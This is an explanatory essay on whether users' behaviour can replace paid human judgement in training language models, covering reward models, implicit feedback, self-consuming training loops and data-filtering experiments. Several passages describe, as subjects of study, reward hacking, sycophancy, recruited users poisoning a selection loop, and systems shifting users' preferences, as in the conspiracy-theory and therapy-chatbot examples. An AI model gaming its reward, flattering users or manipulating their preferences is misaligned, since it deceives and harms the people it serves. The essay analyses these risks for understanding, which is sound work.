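# Will people still need to choose what AI systems learn from, or can usage data do it?

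## What is being asked, and where human judgement enters training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get their abilities and manner from the data that developers train them on. Developers pay people to select, rate or write some of this data. Developers also hold a growing record of what users do with a model's output, such as which suggestions they keep, which answers they complain about and when they give up. Whether this record could replace the paid judgement is partly a practical question of cost and quality, and partly a question of who decides what a good answer is.

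Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes how a poet works for Surge, a company that supplies AI developers with human judgements. The poet reads two machine-written poems side by side, rates and comments on each, and goes on to the next pair. A programmer who uses Copilot, the coding assistant of the code-hosting company GitHub, keeps, changes or deletes the lines it suggests. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on such behaviour, including "outputs accepted or modified by you", unless the user opts out. The poet rates the poems only because a developer wants the ratings, whereas the programmer would have kept or deleted the lines anyway.

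### The points at which someone selects

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example of the stages of training because the institute published the data and code for all of them. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large collection of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with a pool of 9 trillion tokens and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it. That is too much for any team to read, so they chose the sources, used software to remove duplicates, set the proportions of each kind of text and repeated the documents that scored higher on quality. To make these choices with less computation, they trained small models on candidate data and compared the results on benchmarks. At this stage, people choose the filters and measures of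 quality, and software applies them to the documents.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour with examples, preferences and rewards. It usually begins with example answers, which teach a model that only continues text to respond to questions. In the early years, people wrote these answers. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that language models became better than people at writing them within a year or two of the first chatbots, and that people have since moved to writing the prompts and working on problems at the edge of what models can do.

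The poet's work belongs to the next stage, preference training. In its classic form a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The rater may mark the strength of the preference on a scale of five or eight points, but developers often reduce the mark to a bare "chosen" and "rejected", as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes. They then train a reward model, a model that predicts the human verdict by giving any answer a numerical score, r. In the standard formula, which bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

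P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that people made. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by 2 points has a chance of about 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the reward model learns which of two answers is better without learning whether either is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may just be less wrong than the other. In the final step, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the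 pairs of answers.

For some prompts a developer needs no rater, because a program can check the answer to a sum or whether every sentence of a reply begins with the letter g. Lambert contrasts these cases with two machine-written poems about a goldfish and asks which is better. Answering that takes taste, the ability to tell better from worse when no test can decide, often without being able to state a rule. The essay *Can Machines Learn Taste?* quotes the founder of a start-up that sells such judgements, who calls taste "the bar of quality in the absence of correctness" and regards it as a skill that people can train. If taste is a skill, it matters who judges, and ten practised readers may know more about a poem than a million casual ones, whereas if taste is only liking, the casual readers are the better source because there are more of them.

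Developers have also tried to write taste down in rubrics, which are lists of criteria by which an answer earns points. Lambert reproduces a rubric with ten criteria for a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which anyone can check by counting. Another requires the answer to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Both are labelled hard rules, but applying the second takes taste. In many training pipelines, a language model drafts the rubric for each prompt from general instructions. One set of instructions that Lambert prints calls for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 and negative weights for common mistakes. The people who write such instructions contribute an opinion about what rubrics should contain, which is then applied to thousands of answers they never see.

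Finally, someone approves a model for release. During one stage of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues ran two versions in parallel, merged models and used evaluations to choose the final one. They had also chosen the evaluations. In the suite that guided development, they added examples to noisy tasks or removed those tasks. Once a task is removed from the suite, it no longer affects which data the developers prefer.

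### Proxies and reward hacking

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and the two can differ. If raters favour long answers slightly more than they should, the reward model learns that preference along with the rest of their judgement. Reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever raises the score, then produces padding. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without the quality that the developer set out to measure. Sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them, can arise in the same way if raters reward agreement. Lambert names wordiness and sycophancy among the biases that preference data can carry into a model.

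To keep a model from exploiting errors in the score, developers commonly penalise it for moving away from its starting version. Training maximises r − βD, where r is the score, D measures how far the model has moved, and the developer sets β. A large β prevents this exploitation but also keeps the model from improving much, and no value of β corrects the errors. Signals from ordinary use are also proxies for quality. For example, a programmer keeping a line of code suggests that the line is good, but programmers in a hurry also keep bad lines.

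### From deliberate judgement to by-product

The same distinction arose well before chatbots in recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news based on past behaviour. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018), in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, place explicit and implicit feedback on a continuum and distinguish them by intention. Explicit feedback is a deliberate assessment, while implicit feedback comes from actions that people took for other reasons. The sources of judgement that matter for training AI models fall along this continuum roughly as follows, from most to least deliberate.

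| Source | What the person does | For what purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit curation | Judges, selects, rates or writes data on request | To train a model | Comparing two poems, writing a model answer |
| User rating | Chooses to press a button in a product | To approve or complain, for reasons of their own | Thumbs-up, heart |
| Community trace | Leaves a public record of what a group values | To credit or inform other people | Citation, link, upvote |
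| Implicit signal | Uses the product | To get something done | Edit kept, follow-up complaint, time spent, return visit |

Some signals are so implicit that people hardly know they give them. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people's mouse movements as they read chatbot answers and used the readers' webcams to track where on the page they looked.

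Community traces, such as citations, are harder to classify. A scholar who cites a paper has usually thought about it, but makes the citation for colleagues, not for a model. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, Oard and Kim (1998) asked whether implicit feedback could replace explicit ratings, and they counted citations and web links as implicit, along with reading time. That grouping hides a large difference in how much thought goes into each act. If a model learned good judgement from citations, that would be weak evidence that another could learn it from pauses in scrolling.

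The thumbs-up button needs its own category. Jannach and colleagues class it as explicit feedback, though they concede that a user who gives a star rating may mainly want a personal reminder or a way to inform other users. The user who presses the button does mean to judge. But unlike the poet, this user follows no instructions and usually sees only one answer, and the developer hears only from those who choose to press. Some products show two answers and ask which the user prefers, which makes the task close to the poet's, though the user is unpaid and unselected.

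A user who copies an answer does not state an opinion of it. Oard and Kim list cutting and pasting among the behaviours from which a system might infer value. The inference is often sound, as when a user copies an answer into a report because it is good. But another user might copy the same answer into a second chatbot to ask what is wrong with it, and a log that records only copying would be the same in both cases. Jannach and colleagues raise the same difficulty about viewing time, which can reflect interest, trouble understanding the text or a distraction.

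Researchers disagree most about how to classify a user's reply to an answer, such as "no, shorter please". Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, distinguish prompts, which steer a model before it acts, from feedback, which assesses what it has done. This message does both. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) treats such follow-up turns as implicit human feedback. A survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), uses "implicit" only for what a system infers from actions, and has separate classes for critiques and direct edits. Under the survey's scheme, even a programmer who rewrites a suggested line is giving corrective rather than implicit feedback.

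A person's purpose is the more useful test of whether their feedback is implicit, because the question here is whether developers must ask people for judgements. The user wants a shorter answer and the programmer wants working code. Neither is trying to train a model, so the signals they leave are implicit. These signals are still much more informative than a copied answer, because they show what was wrong with the output.

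### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a person. It does not fit naturally on the scale, because no person acts, either on request or in passing, when it makes a judgement. Much of its appeal is its low cost. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent.

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference stage used 125,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from the output of 23 other models. For another 125,000 pairs, the developers treated a large model's answer as better and a much smaller model's answer as worse, without any person or model judging them.

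Human judgement still enters training indirectly when an AI model does the judging. An AI judge follows instructions and has learned from text that people wrote, and often from people's ratings. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a model then decides which of two answers better fits a principle from that list. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. If he is right, collecting more comparisons tends to cancel out individual raters' mistakes, but not a bias that an AI judge applies every time.

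### What "necessary" and "absorbed" can mean

The narrowest claim that human judgement is necessary is that a person must look at each poem, answer or line of code and mark it better or worse. Olmo 3's preference pairs are already evidence against this, at least for one stage of training in one family of models.

People may instead be needed to choose the signal and the goal. Somebody decided that the larger model's answer should count as the better one. A company that trains on its users' behaviour also has to decide whether success means a line of code that the programmer keeps for a minute or one still in the program a month later, and it cannot get that decision from the data. Paid curation involves such choices too. Fast Company reports that staff at Surge decide which experts to recruit, how to word their instructions and whose choices weigh more, and that the client then decides for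 itself what "good" means.

People may also be needed to check the result by reading what the finished model writes and judging whether its score rose because the poems improved or because it learned to raise the score without writing better poems. An automatic check would rely on another proxy, with its own errors. Checking a sample takes far fewer judgements than labelling a whole dataset, so human work could shrink a great deal without disappearing.

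A different kind of claim is that people have a right to decide what AI systems aim at, because those systems exist to serve them. Someone may hold this view however well a machine could guess people's wishes. A perfect forecast of an election does not replace the vote, and a model that predicted every poet's verdict would not weaken the poets' claim to a say. Experiments can test whether people must label items and can help to show how much checking a system needs, but they cannot settle who has the authority to set the goal.

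"Absorbed" is ambiguous too. In the weaker sense, a reward model absorbs poets' judgement by learning from many thousands of their comparisons, after which it can rank new poems as they would without their help. The stronger claim is that usage data absorbs the need for such comparisons, so that the developer never has to hire poets, because what readers do with poems already contains the same information. A reward model that works well supports only the weaker claim, and even this absorption may not last. People's preferences drift, as Lambert observes, so a reward model that learned from last year's poems can misjudge this year's. Developers also want comparisons of answers from their current models, since different models write in different ways.

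One view is that usage data, at sufficient scale, contains all the information about quality that paid judges supply, so developers will stop needing them. The opposing view is that usage data shows what people did but not what they would call good on reflection, so people must keep judging outputs and deciding how much weight to give the data.

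## Theory: what behaviour reveals about what people value

The two views disagree about how much a developer can infer from an action. Most methods for making such inferences use the same model of choice, which psychologists and economists also use. A person picks one option from a set, and the chance of picking an option rises exponentially with its value:

P(option) = e^(β × value of the option) / (sum of e^(β × value) over all the options)

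The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight β in reinforcement learning.) A person with a β of zero picks at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the best option. With two options and a β of 1, the model is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use.

### Actions as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied this formula to many kinds of behaviour that do not look like answers to a question. They wrote about robots, but the reasoning carries over to chatbots. To read an action as a choice, an observer has to specify which options the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour. Both are obvious when a rater compares two outputs. When someone switches a robot off, it stays where it is, whereas if they had done nothing, it would have finished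 what it was doing. The robot can therefore infer that the person prefers the first outcome. Even a clean carpet next to a paved path is evidence, because people must have taken care not to walk on it.

Ratings fit the same scheme. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a machine according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat rewarding the machine as choosing what it did over what the person expected. If thumbs-up buttons work this way, a user who expects little will give a mediocre answer a thumbs-up, and the same answer will get fewer thumbs-up as users get used to better answers.

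Since every action is a choice in this scheme, a developer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. The poet's comparisons and the programmer's edits could go into one calculation. Paid judgements have no special status in the mathematics, which favours the view that usage data could replace them. But the calculation works only if the developer knows what options people had and how reliably they chose among them.

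Suppose a chatbot drafts a letter worth 6 to its user. A perfect letter would be worth 8, but rewriting the draft to make it perfect would take effort worth 3. Rewriting would leave the user with 8 − 3 = 5, so a fully reliable user keeps the draft. An observer who knows the value of a perfect letter and the effort of rewriting can conclude only that the draft is worth more than 5, since the user would also have kept a draft worth 5.1 or 7.9. An observer who overlooks the effort will think the user could have had a perfect letter just as easily, and will conclude that the draft is at least as good as one.

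A million more users who need the same effort to rewrite the letter would add nothing to this conclusion. Users who need a different amount would, because someone who can rewrite it for an effort of 1 ends up with 7 and will not keep a draft worth 6. The developer then knows that the draft's value lies between 5 and 7, provided it knows how much effort rewriting takes each group. A paid rater who sees the draft next to the perfect letter needs no effort to choose the better one, so the choice shows directly that the draft falls short. The developer also knows what the rater's options were, because it chose them. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. When the options are implicit, people can choose among far more possibilities than anyone could show them, but the observer may be wrong about what those possibilities were.

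Real users are not fully reliable. With a β of 1, a user keeps the draft worth 6 with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−(6 − 5)), or about 73 per cent, and a draft worth 8 with a probability of about 95 per cent. A developer can therefore estimate a draft's value from the share of users who keep it, more precisely than if users were perfectly reliable, but only if it knows β. A keeping rate of 73 per cent also fits a draft worth 7 with users whose β is 0.5, or a draft worth 5.5 with users whose β is 2. To measure β, the developer could give people some choices where it already knows which option is better, but this means asking people for judgements again. Even then, "value" in the model is only whatever drove the choice, which may be an impulse that the person would reject on reflection.

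The framework can also help developers decide when to ask people for feedback. Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner request whichever kind of feedback would teach it most. Demonstrations taught it most at the start, when it knew little, and comparisons taught it more later. Developers use example answers and preference pairs in the same order. The calculation can also account for the time people spend giving feedback. By this reasoning, a developer would collect usage data anyway, because it takes no extra time from anyone, and would ask people for a judgement only when it would add enough to that data to justify their time. However, Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

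### Users who do not react

Usage data also contain gaps, since many users read an answer and leave no trace of what they thought of it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this problem with a method they call ImplicitRM. Several of them work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. They use copying an answer as their example of a reaction and model it as a product:

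copy = liking × acting

A copy appears in the log only if the user likes the answer and is disposed to react. If no copy appears, the user may not have liked the answer, or may have liked it without bothering to copy it. A developer who counts every missing copy as disapproval therefore counts many satisfied users as dissatisfied.

The error would matter less if it affected all answers equally. But people copy factual answers into their notes and rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The chance that a satisfied user reacts is called the propensity. Suppose that answer A satisfies more users than answer B, but that B is the kind of answer people copy:

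| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 50% |
| Satisfied users who copy the answer | 10% | 30% |
| All users who copy the answer | 8% | 15% |
| Satisfied users among those who do not copy | 78% | 41% |

The log contains only the third row, in which B, the worse answer, looks almost twice as good as A. Dividing each figure by its propensity restores the correct order, with satisfaction of 80 per cent for A (8 / 0.10) and 50 per cent for B (15 / 0.30). But the log does not contain the propensities. If the developer guesses 20 per cent for A instead of 10, A's estimated satisfaction drops to 40 per cent and B again looks better.

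ImplicitRM estimates the propensities from the same log. It trains two small neural networks on top of a language model, one to predict whether a user will like an answer and the other to predict whether the user is disposed to react. For each answer that nobody copied, the method uses the current predictions to estimate the probability of each explanation. It then adjusts both networks to fit these probabilities and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the estimated probabilities are correct, the training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective computed from users' true preferences.

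That condition assumes away much of the difficulty. A copying rate of 8 per cent could mean that users like 80 per cent of answers and copy 10 per cent of those they like, or that they like 10 per cent and copy 80 per cent of those. Swapping the "liking" and "acting" networks also leaves the objective unchanged, so whatever separates the two must come from elsewhere, such as the networks' starting point or what the underlying language model already represents. The method further assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether users like the answer is independent of whether they are disposed to react. This would fail if hurried users were both harder to please and less likely to copy anything.

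In tests, ImplicitRM recovered preferences better than its rivals did. Wang and colleagues used three datasets in which every answer already had a rating, and measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model could explain. A model that treated missing reactions as disapproval explained 12 per cent on HelpSteer, 15 per cent on UltraFeedback and 55 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF. ImplicitRM explained 31, 52 and 79 per cent, and the best of the other methods 28, 48 and 75. ImplicitRM's figure on HelpSteer fell to 24 per cent when it no longer allowed for satisfied users who do not react, and to 22 per cent when it could not learn how propensity varies. Even with both corrections, most of the variation on HelpSteer remained unexplained.

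They also used the reward models to train two small language models to avoid harmful answers. An AI judge gave one of them a score of 0.84 on HarmBench, a safety test, after training with the naive reward model and 0.93 after training with ImplicitRM.

The researchers simulated all the copying in these experiments. They used a preset probability to decide whether each satisfied user would react, and hid the other ratings. The simulated copies therefore followed the equation that the method assumes. The results suggest that the correction works when the equation holds, but they are not evidence that people's copying follows it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that a copy means approval is a limitation, and mention misclicks. The assumption also fails when a user copies an answer to have it checked elsewhere.

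Developers can estimate propensities more dependably by asking some users whether they were satisfied. If a developer asked 400 randomly chosen readers of answer A, it could estimate the share who were satisfied with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Comparing that share with the copying rate would give the propensity, which the developer could then apply to millions of similar answers. A few requested judgements would make a large log usable, as long as the people who reply resemble those who do not and propensity varies little among answers of the same kind. Developers would still need some explicit curation, but much less of it.

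### Training on what users picked

So far in this section, the outputs that users react to have stayed fixed. In a product, however, a developer can train the next model on the outputs that users liked, and users then choose among that model's outputs. Earlier studies of models trained on their own output found model collapse, a loss of quality or variety over repeated rounds of training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that people usually select machine-made content before it enters training data. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures.

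The effect of such selection is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer writing style A and the rest prefer style B. A model offers two drafts, a random user picks one, and the developer retrains the model on the picks. If the model writes in style A with probability p, both drafts are in style A with probability p². The drafts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and then 60 per cent of users pick A. The next model therefore writes in style A with probability

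p' = p² + 1.2p(1 − p)

A's share starts at 50 per cent and rises to 55, 60 and 65 per cent in the first three rounds. It reaches 89 per cent after ten rounds and about 99 per cent after twenty. The same formula can be written as p' = p + 0.2p(1 − p), which shows that the share keeps growing until style B is gone. B would still disappear with a majority of 51 per cent, but A's share would grow a tenth as fast at each step.

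Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that when a model learns only from users' picks, its expected reward rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the reward still varies among its outputs. The process stops only when all outputs have the same, highest reward. In the limit of many candidates, t rounds of this training have the same effect as preference training with a penalty weight of 1/t, so the model moves further from its starting version as the rounds go on. The developer needs neither a reward model nor any record of the rejected outputs. This is the best theoretical support for the view that usage data can replace paid comparisons.

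However, the result assumes that all users share a single reward, and the totals of picks between two drafts cannot confirm this. The figure of 60 per cent might mean that every user slightly prefers A but picks inconsistently, in which case everyone wants a model that always writes in style A. The totals would be the same if 60 per cent of users always wanted A and 40 per cent always wanted B, but that model would then never give the 40 per cent the style they want. If these users see a single draft, the share who get their preferred style rises from 50 to 60 per cent as the model shifts to always writing in style A, but among those who prefer B it falls from 50 per cent to zero. If they choose between two drafts, 75 per cent find their preferred style at the start. This share peaks at 76 per cent when the model writes in style A 60 per cent of the time, then falls to 60 per cent as training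 continues.

Researchers could distinguish the two cases by offering users more drafts. If every user slightly preferred A, its share would rise faster with more drafts, going from 50 per cent to 60, then 69, then 77 with a very long list. If each user had a fixed favourite, B's supporters would find their style more often with more drafts, so A's share would settle at 60 per cent with a very long list, compared with 80 per cent with three drafts.

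Output also narrowed when Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and an image classifier in place of users. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In a second test, the classifier favoured pictures it could identify with confidence, whatever their class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Selecting for clear pictures therefore also favoured certain subjects, although nobody had asked for that.

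The usual remedy is to mix in data that did not come from the loop. Suppose the fresh data in the two-style example contain both styles equally. A's share then settles at about 55 per cent if fresh data make up half of each training set, at 79 per cent if they make up a tenth, and at 98 per cent if they make up a hundredth. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model stays within a fixed distance of that data while its expected reward remains higher than at the start. In their image experiment, the classes stayed roughly equal when the training mix was two parts real data to one part selected output.

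Fresh data preserve variety, but someone has to decide which variety to preserve. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) leave that decision to the developer, who names the features to protect, sets a minimum share for each, and enters the cost of each kind of example. An algorithm then looks for the cheapest mix of reference data that will keep the model above those minimums. In one test, they required frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 per cent of the pictures. An even mix of all ten classes kept none of the four above the minimum, even though it supplied half the training data. The designed mix kept all four above it while supplying only a third.

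The loop can also be manipulated. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that recruits people to pick bad outputs on a rival's service. They prove that the loop still serves genuine users if the hostile picks correlate positively with what those users want. If the correlation is negative, the guarantee no longer holds, and adding real data is not enough on its own to protect the loop. In the two-style example, if a sixth of all users were recruits who always picked B, A would win only half of the mixed pairs and would stop gaining. With more recruits, B would take over, even though 60 per cent of genuine users prefer A. A developer who relies on picks therefore needs to know who is picking, which is easier with hired raters than with anonymous users.

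Disagreement among honest users is harder to deal with because there is no one to exclude. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to raters with differing and inconsistent preferences and proves that the expected reward still rises from round to round. As with the two styles, the average can rise while a minority becomes worse off. *The Alignment Game* (2025) considers two parties who repeatedly select from a model's output and want different things, as a company and its users might. It proves that no such process can do all three of the following: preserve content in the areas where they disagree, give both parties equal influence, and lead to a result that does not depend on the model's starting point. The developer has to give up at least one of these properties, and usage data do not determine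 which.

Some of this disagreement disappears if the developer trains on each user's picks separately, or gives the model information about who is asking. For users who always want A, its share would then grow from 50 to 75 and then 94 per cent in two rounds. B's share would grow the same way for users who always want B, so no minority style would vanish. But each user supplies far fewer picks than the whole population, so chance affects the results more. Separate training also works best for people with clear, stable tastes. Someone who wavers between the styles but slightly prefers A would end up with only A, because the same formula applies to one person's inconsistent picks.

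### Preferences that the system changes

Tastes may shift because of what people see. Wei and colleagues add this to the loop by moving users' preferences a little towards the model's average output after each round. They cite evidence that biased writing assistants changed their users' opinions. When the model learns only from picks, the model and its users can together settle in as many states as there are kinds of output. Whichever kind has a large enough early lead takes over, and users come to prefer it. A developer looking at the data then would see perfectly satisfied users and no sign that a different start would have led to different tastes.

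Their image experiment does not isolate the effect of drifting preferences. Users who initially preferred aeroplanes ended up with over 95 per cent aeroplanes after twenty rounds, and users who initially preferred cats ended up with cats. But the model of Ferbach and colleagues also collapsed to aeroplanes, although the preference in that experiment never changed.

Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference data, the system reaches the same stable outcome wherever it starts. The constants in the proof require selected output to make up less than a sixth of the training set even when users' preferences are extremely weak, and less than one part in ten billion at the preference strength used in the main experiment. Yet in that experiment, 10 per cent selected output still gave a stable and nearly even mix. Wei and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, and it is of little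 help to a developer choosing how much selected output to include.

If a system can change what people want, it is unclear which of their wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. His first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises the total, scoring each exposure by his preferences at the time, will convert him, and the log would contain one complaint followed by lasting satisfaction.

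Serving only Bob's original preferences is not a general solution. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a reward model from a client who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because a client influenced by the chatbot may ask for more of the same. The same could happen with a chatbot trained separately on each user's picks.

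Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system will have some incentive to influence people however far ahead it plans. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because it counts only the initial loss. But it would choose clickbait, which gains attention now and loses trust later, while a system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

They then compare eight possible objectives, including people's preferences at the start, at each moment, at the end, and as they would have developed without the system. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without it. In Bob's case, this rules out any action. But inaction is not always right, since people go to teachers and therapists to change.

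The analysis assumes the developer knows exactly what the person wants at every stage, so better usage data would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues note that one can make the influence look welcome by changing the story behind Bob's numbers, without changing the numbers. Someone has to decide whether a change in a person's preferences is an improvement, and that is a judgement about what counts as good.

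Paid ratings have the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary preference training to the objective that counts only a person's final view, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. A model can therefore raise its score by persuading the rater, as sycophantic models do. But paid raters don't usually use the model for months, so their tastes have less time to change.

### How large the effects are

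These results show what can happen under stated assumptions, but how much of it happens in practice depends on quantities that are assumed in the theory. In the two-style example, the minority style keeps 45 per cent of the output if half the training data are fresh, but 2 per cent if only a hundredth of the data are. The share of fresh data in a real product depends on how its developer mixes data. How fast users' preferences shift is just as uncertain. Wei and colleagues assumed that preferences move a hundredth of the way towards the model's output in each round, but they did not measure this rate.

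The experiments do not supply the missing figures either. Classifiers stood in for people in the image studies, and the copying that ImplicitRM learned from was simulated. Carroll and colleagues offer their examples as proof that each objective can fail, and call for work in more realistic settings with data from real people. Propensities, the effort of rewriting and the reliability of users all vary by product and task. A developer could estimate them by changing what some users see and asking a sample of those users what they think of it, but could not get them from the choice model or the usage log alone.

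## Experiments comparing hand-picked data with automatically filtered data

Researchers can also test directly whether people need to pick training data, by selecting data in two ways, training a model on each selection and comparing how well the models perform. Most such experiments compare human picking, or filters that people designed, with automatic measures of quality, such as a classifier's score or a model's error on text it has not seen. Because the experiments described here replace human picking with these measures rather than with usage data, they can help show whether people must judge individual items, but not whether users' behaviour could replace that judgement.

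### How a filtering experiment works

A model may do well because of good data, a better design or more computation. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of data by keeping everything else fixed. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, training recipes for models of several sizes, and 53 test tasks. Anyone testing a selection method may change only the documents the model learns from. If a model trained on selection A scores higher than one trained on selection B, the difference comes either from the data or from chance variation between training runs, which Li and colleagues could not study thoroughly.

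Their main score, CORE, averages accuracy over 22 of the tasks, after rescaling it so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. On questions with four options, for example, 25 per cent correct becomes 0 and 62.5 per cent becomes 50. Small test models like those used for Olmo 3 are a good guide to how selection methods will compare in larger models, because the methods tend to keep their order as models grow. Across ten methods, the scores of models with 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores of models with 6.9 billion. For models with 412 million parameters, the correlation was still 0.84.

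The best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them reference texts that served as examples of good data and half random web pages. The classifier scored every page in the pool by its resemblance to the reference texts, and they trained the language model only on the top 10 per cent. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, the classifier raised CORE to 30.2, from 27.5 with rule-based cleaning alone. Asking a language model whether each page would be helpful gave 28.6, and keeping the pages with the best link-based ranking gave 26.1.

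These results for 6.9-billion-parameter models depended heavily on which reference texts the classifier was trained to match. MMLU is a widely used knowledge test on which guessing would score 25.

| Reference texts | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

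OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions with answers, and ELI5 is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues used only ELI5 posts that readers had scored highly, so those scores helped shape the filter. Results were more than 5 points worse with Wikipedia, which many people would choose as a model of good text.

Adding reputable sources directly to the training data gave a similar result. In one test, a third of the training text came from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer sites. Including them raised CORE from 23.7 to 25.9 when the rest came from C4, an older collection of web text, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest came from pages the new classifier had picked.

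The classifier's selection was very good by the standards of 2024. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on it scored 64 per cent on MMLU, close to the 66 per cent of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

### Human ratings as predictors of useful data

Li and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise useful documents. Sixteen volunteers, all graduate students or professors in AI, marked 499 documents from the pool as good or bad, with three people judging each document. The researchers then measured how often each automatic filter scored a document that people had accepted above one they had rejected, where 50 per cent would be chance. They compared this figure with the CORE score of a model trained on the filter's selection.

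Filters that matched people's judgements more often did not tend to produce better models, as they should have if people could recognise useful data. The filter that prompts a language model about each page matched people's judgements about 82 per cent of the time by this measure, yet its model scored only about 28.5 on CORE. The best and worst word-based classifiers both matched them about 73 per cent of the time, and several word-based classifiers led to scores above 31.

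This does not show that classifiers beat human pickers, because nobody trained a model on text that people had picked, and 499 documents would be far too few for pretraining. The volunteers often disagreed, matching each other on 71 per cent of judgements, but the results were much the same for the 281 documents on which all three agreed.

The instructions asked volunteers whether a document would be useful for training a language model, and encouraged them to look at the tests the model would face. One of the examples of a good document was a noodle recipe, and one of the bad ones was a listing for a telephone prayer line. The task required volunteers to predict what a model would learn from a page, so an excellent judge of prose could still do it poorly.

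A person who judges one page at a time also cannot see the rest of the selection. A recipe may be useful as the first of its kind and nearly worthless as the ten-thousandth. Li and colleagues suspect that human pickers would assemble data with too little variety, but they did not test this. Their result is good evidence against hiring people to label web pages one by one for pretraining, but much weaker evidence about choosing between two poems.

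### Quality scores written by a model

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a language model's ratings were used to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The developers then trained a classifier to predict these scores, and treated the language model's scores as correct when they checked it. Running the classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of processor time, and the resulting collection contains 1.3 trillion tokens. On the MMLU benchmark, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched one trained on Matrix, another open dataset, after learning from almost ten times fewer tokens.

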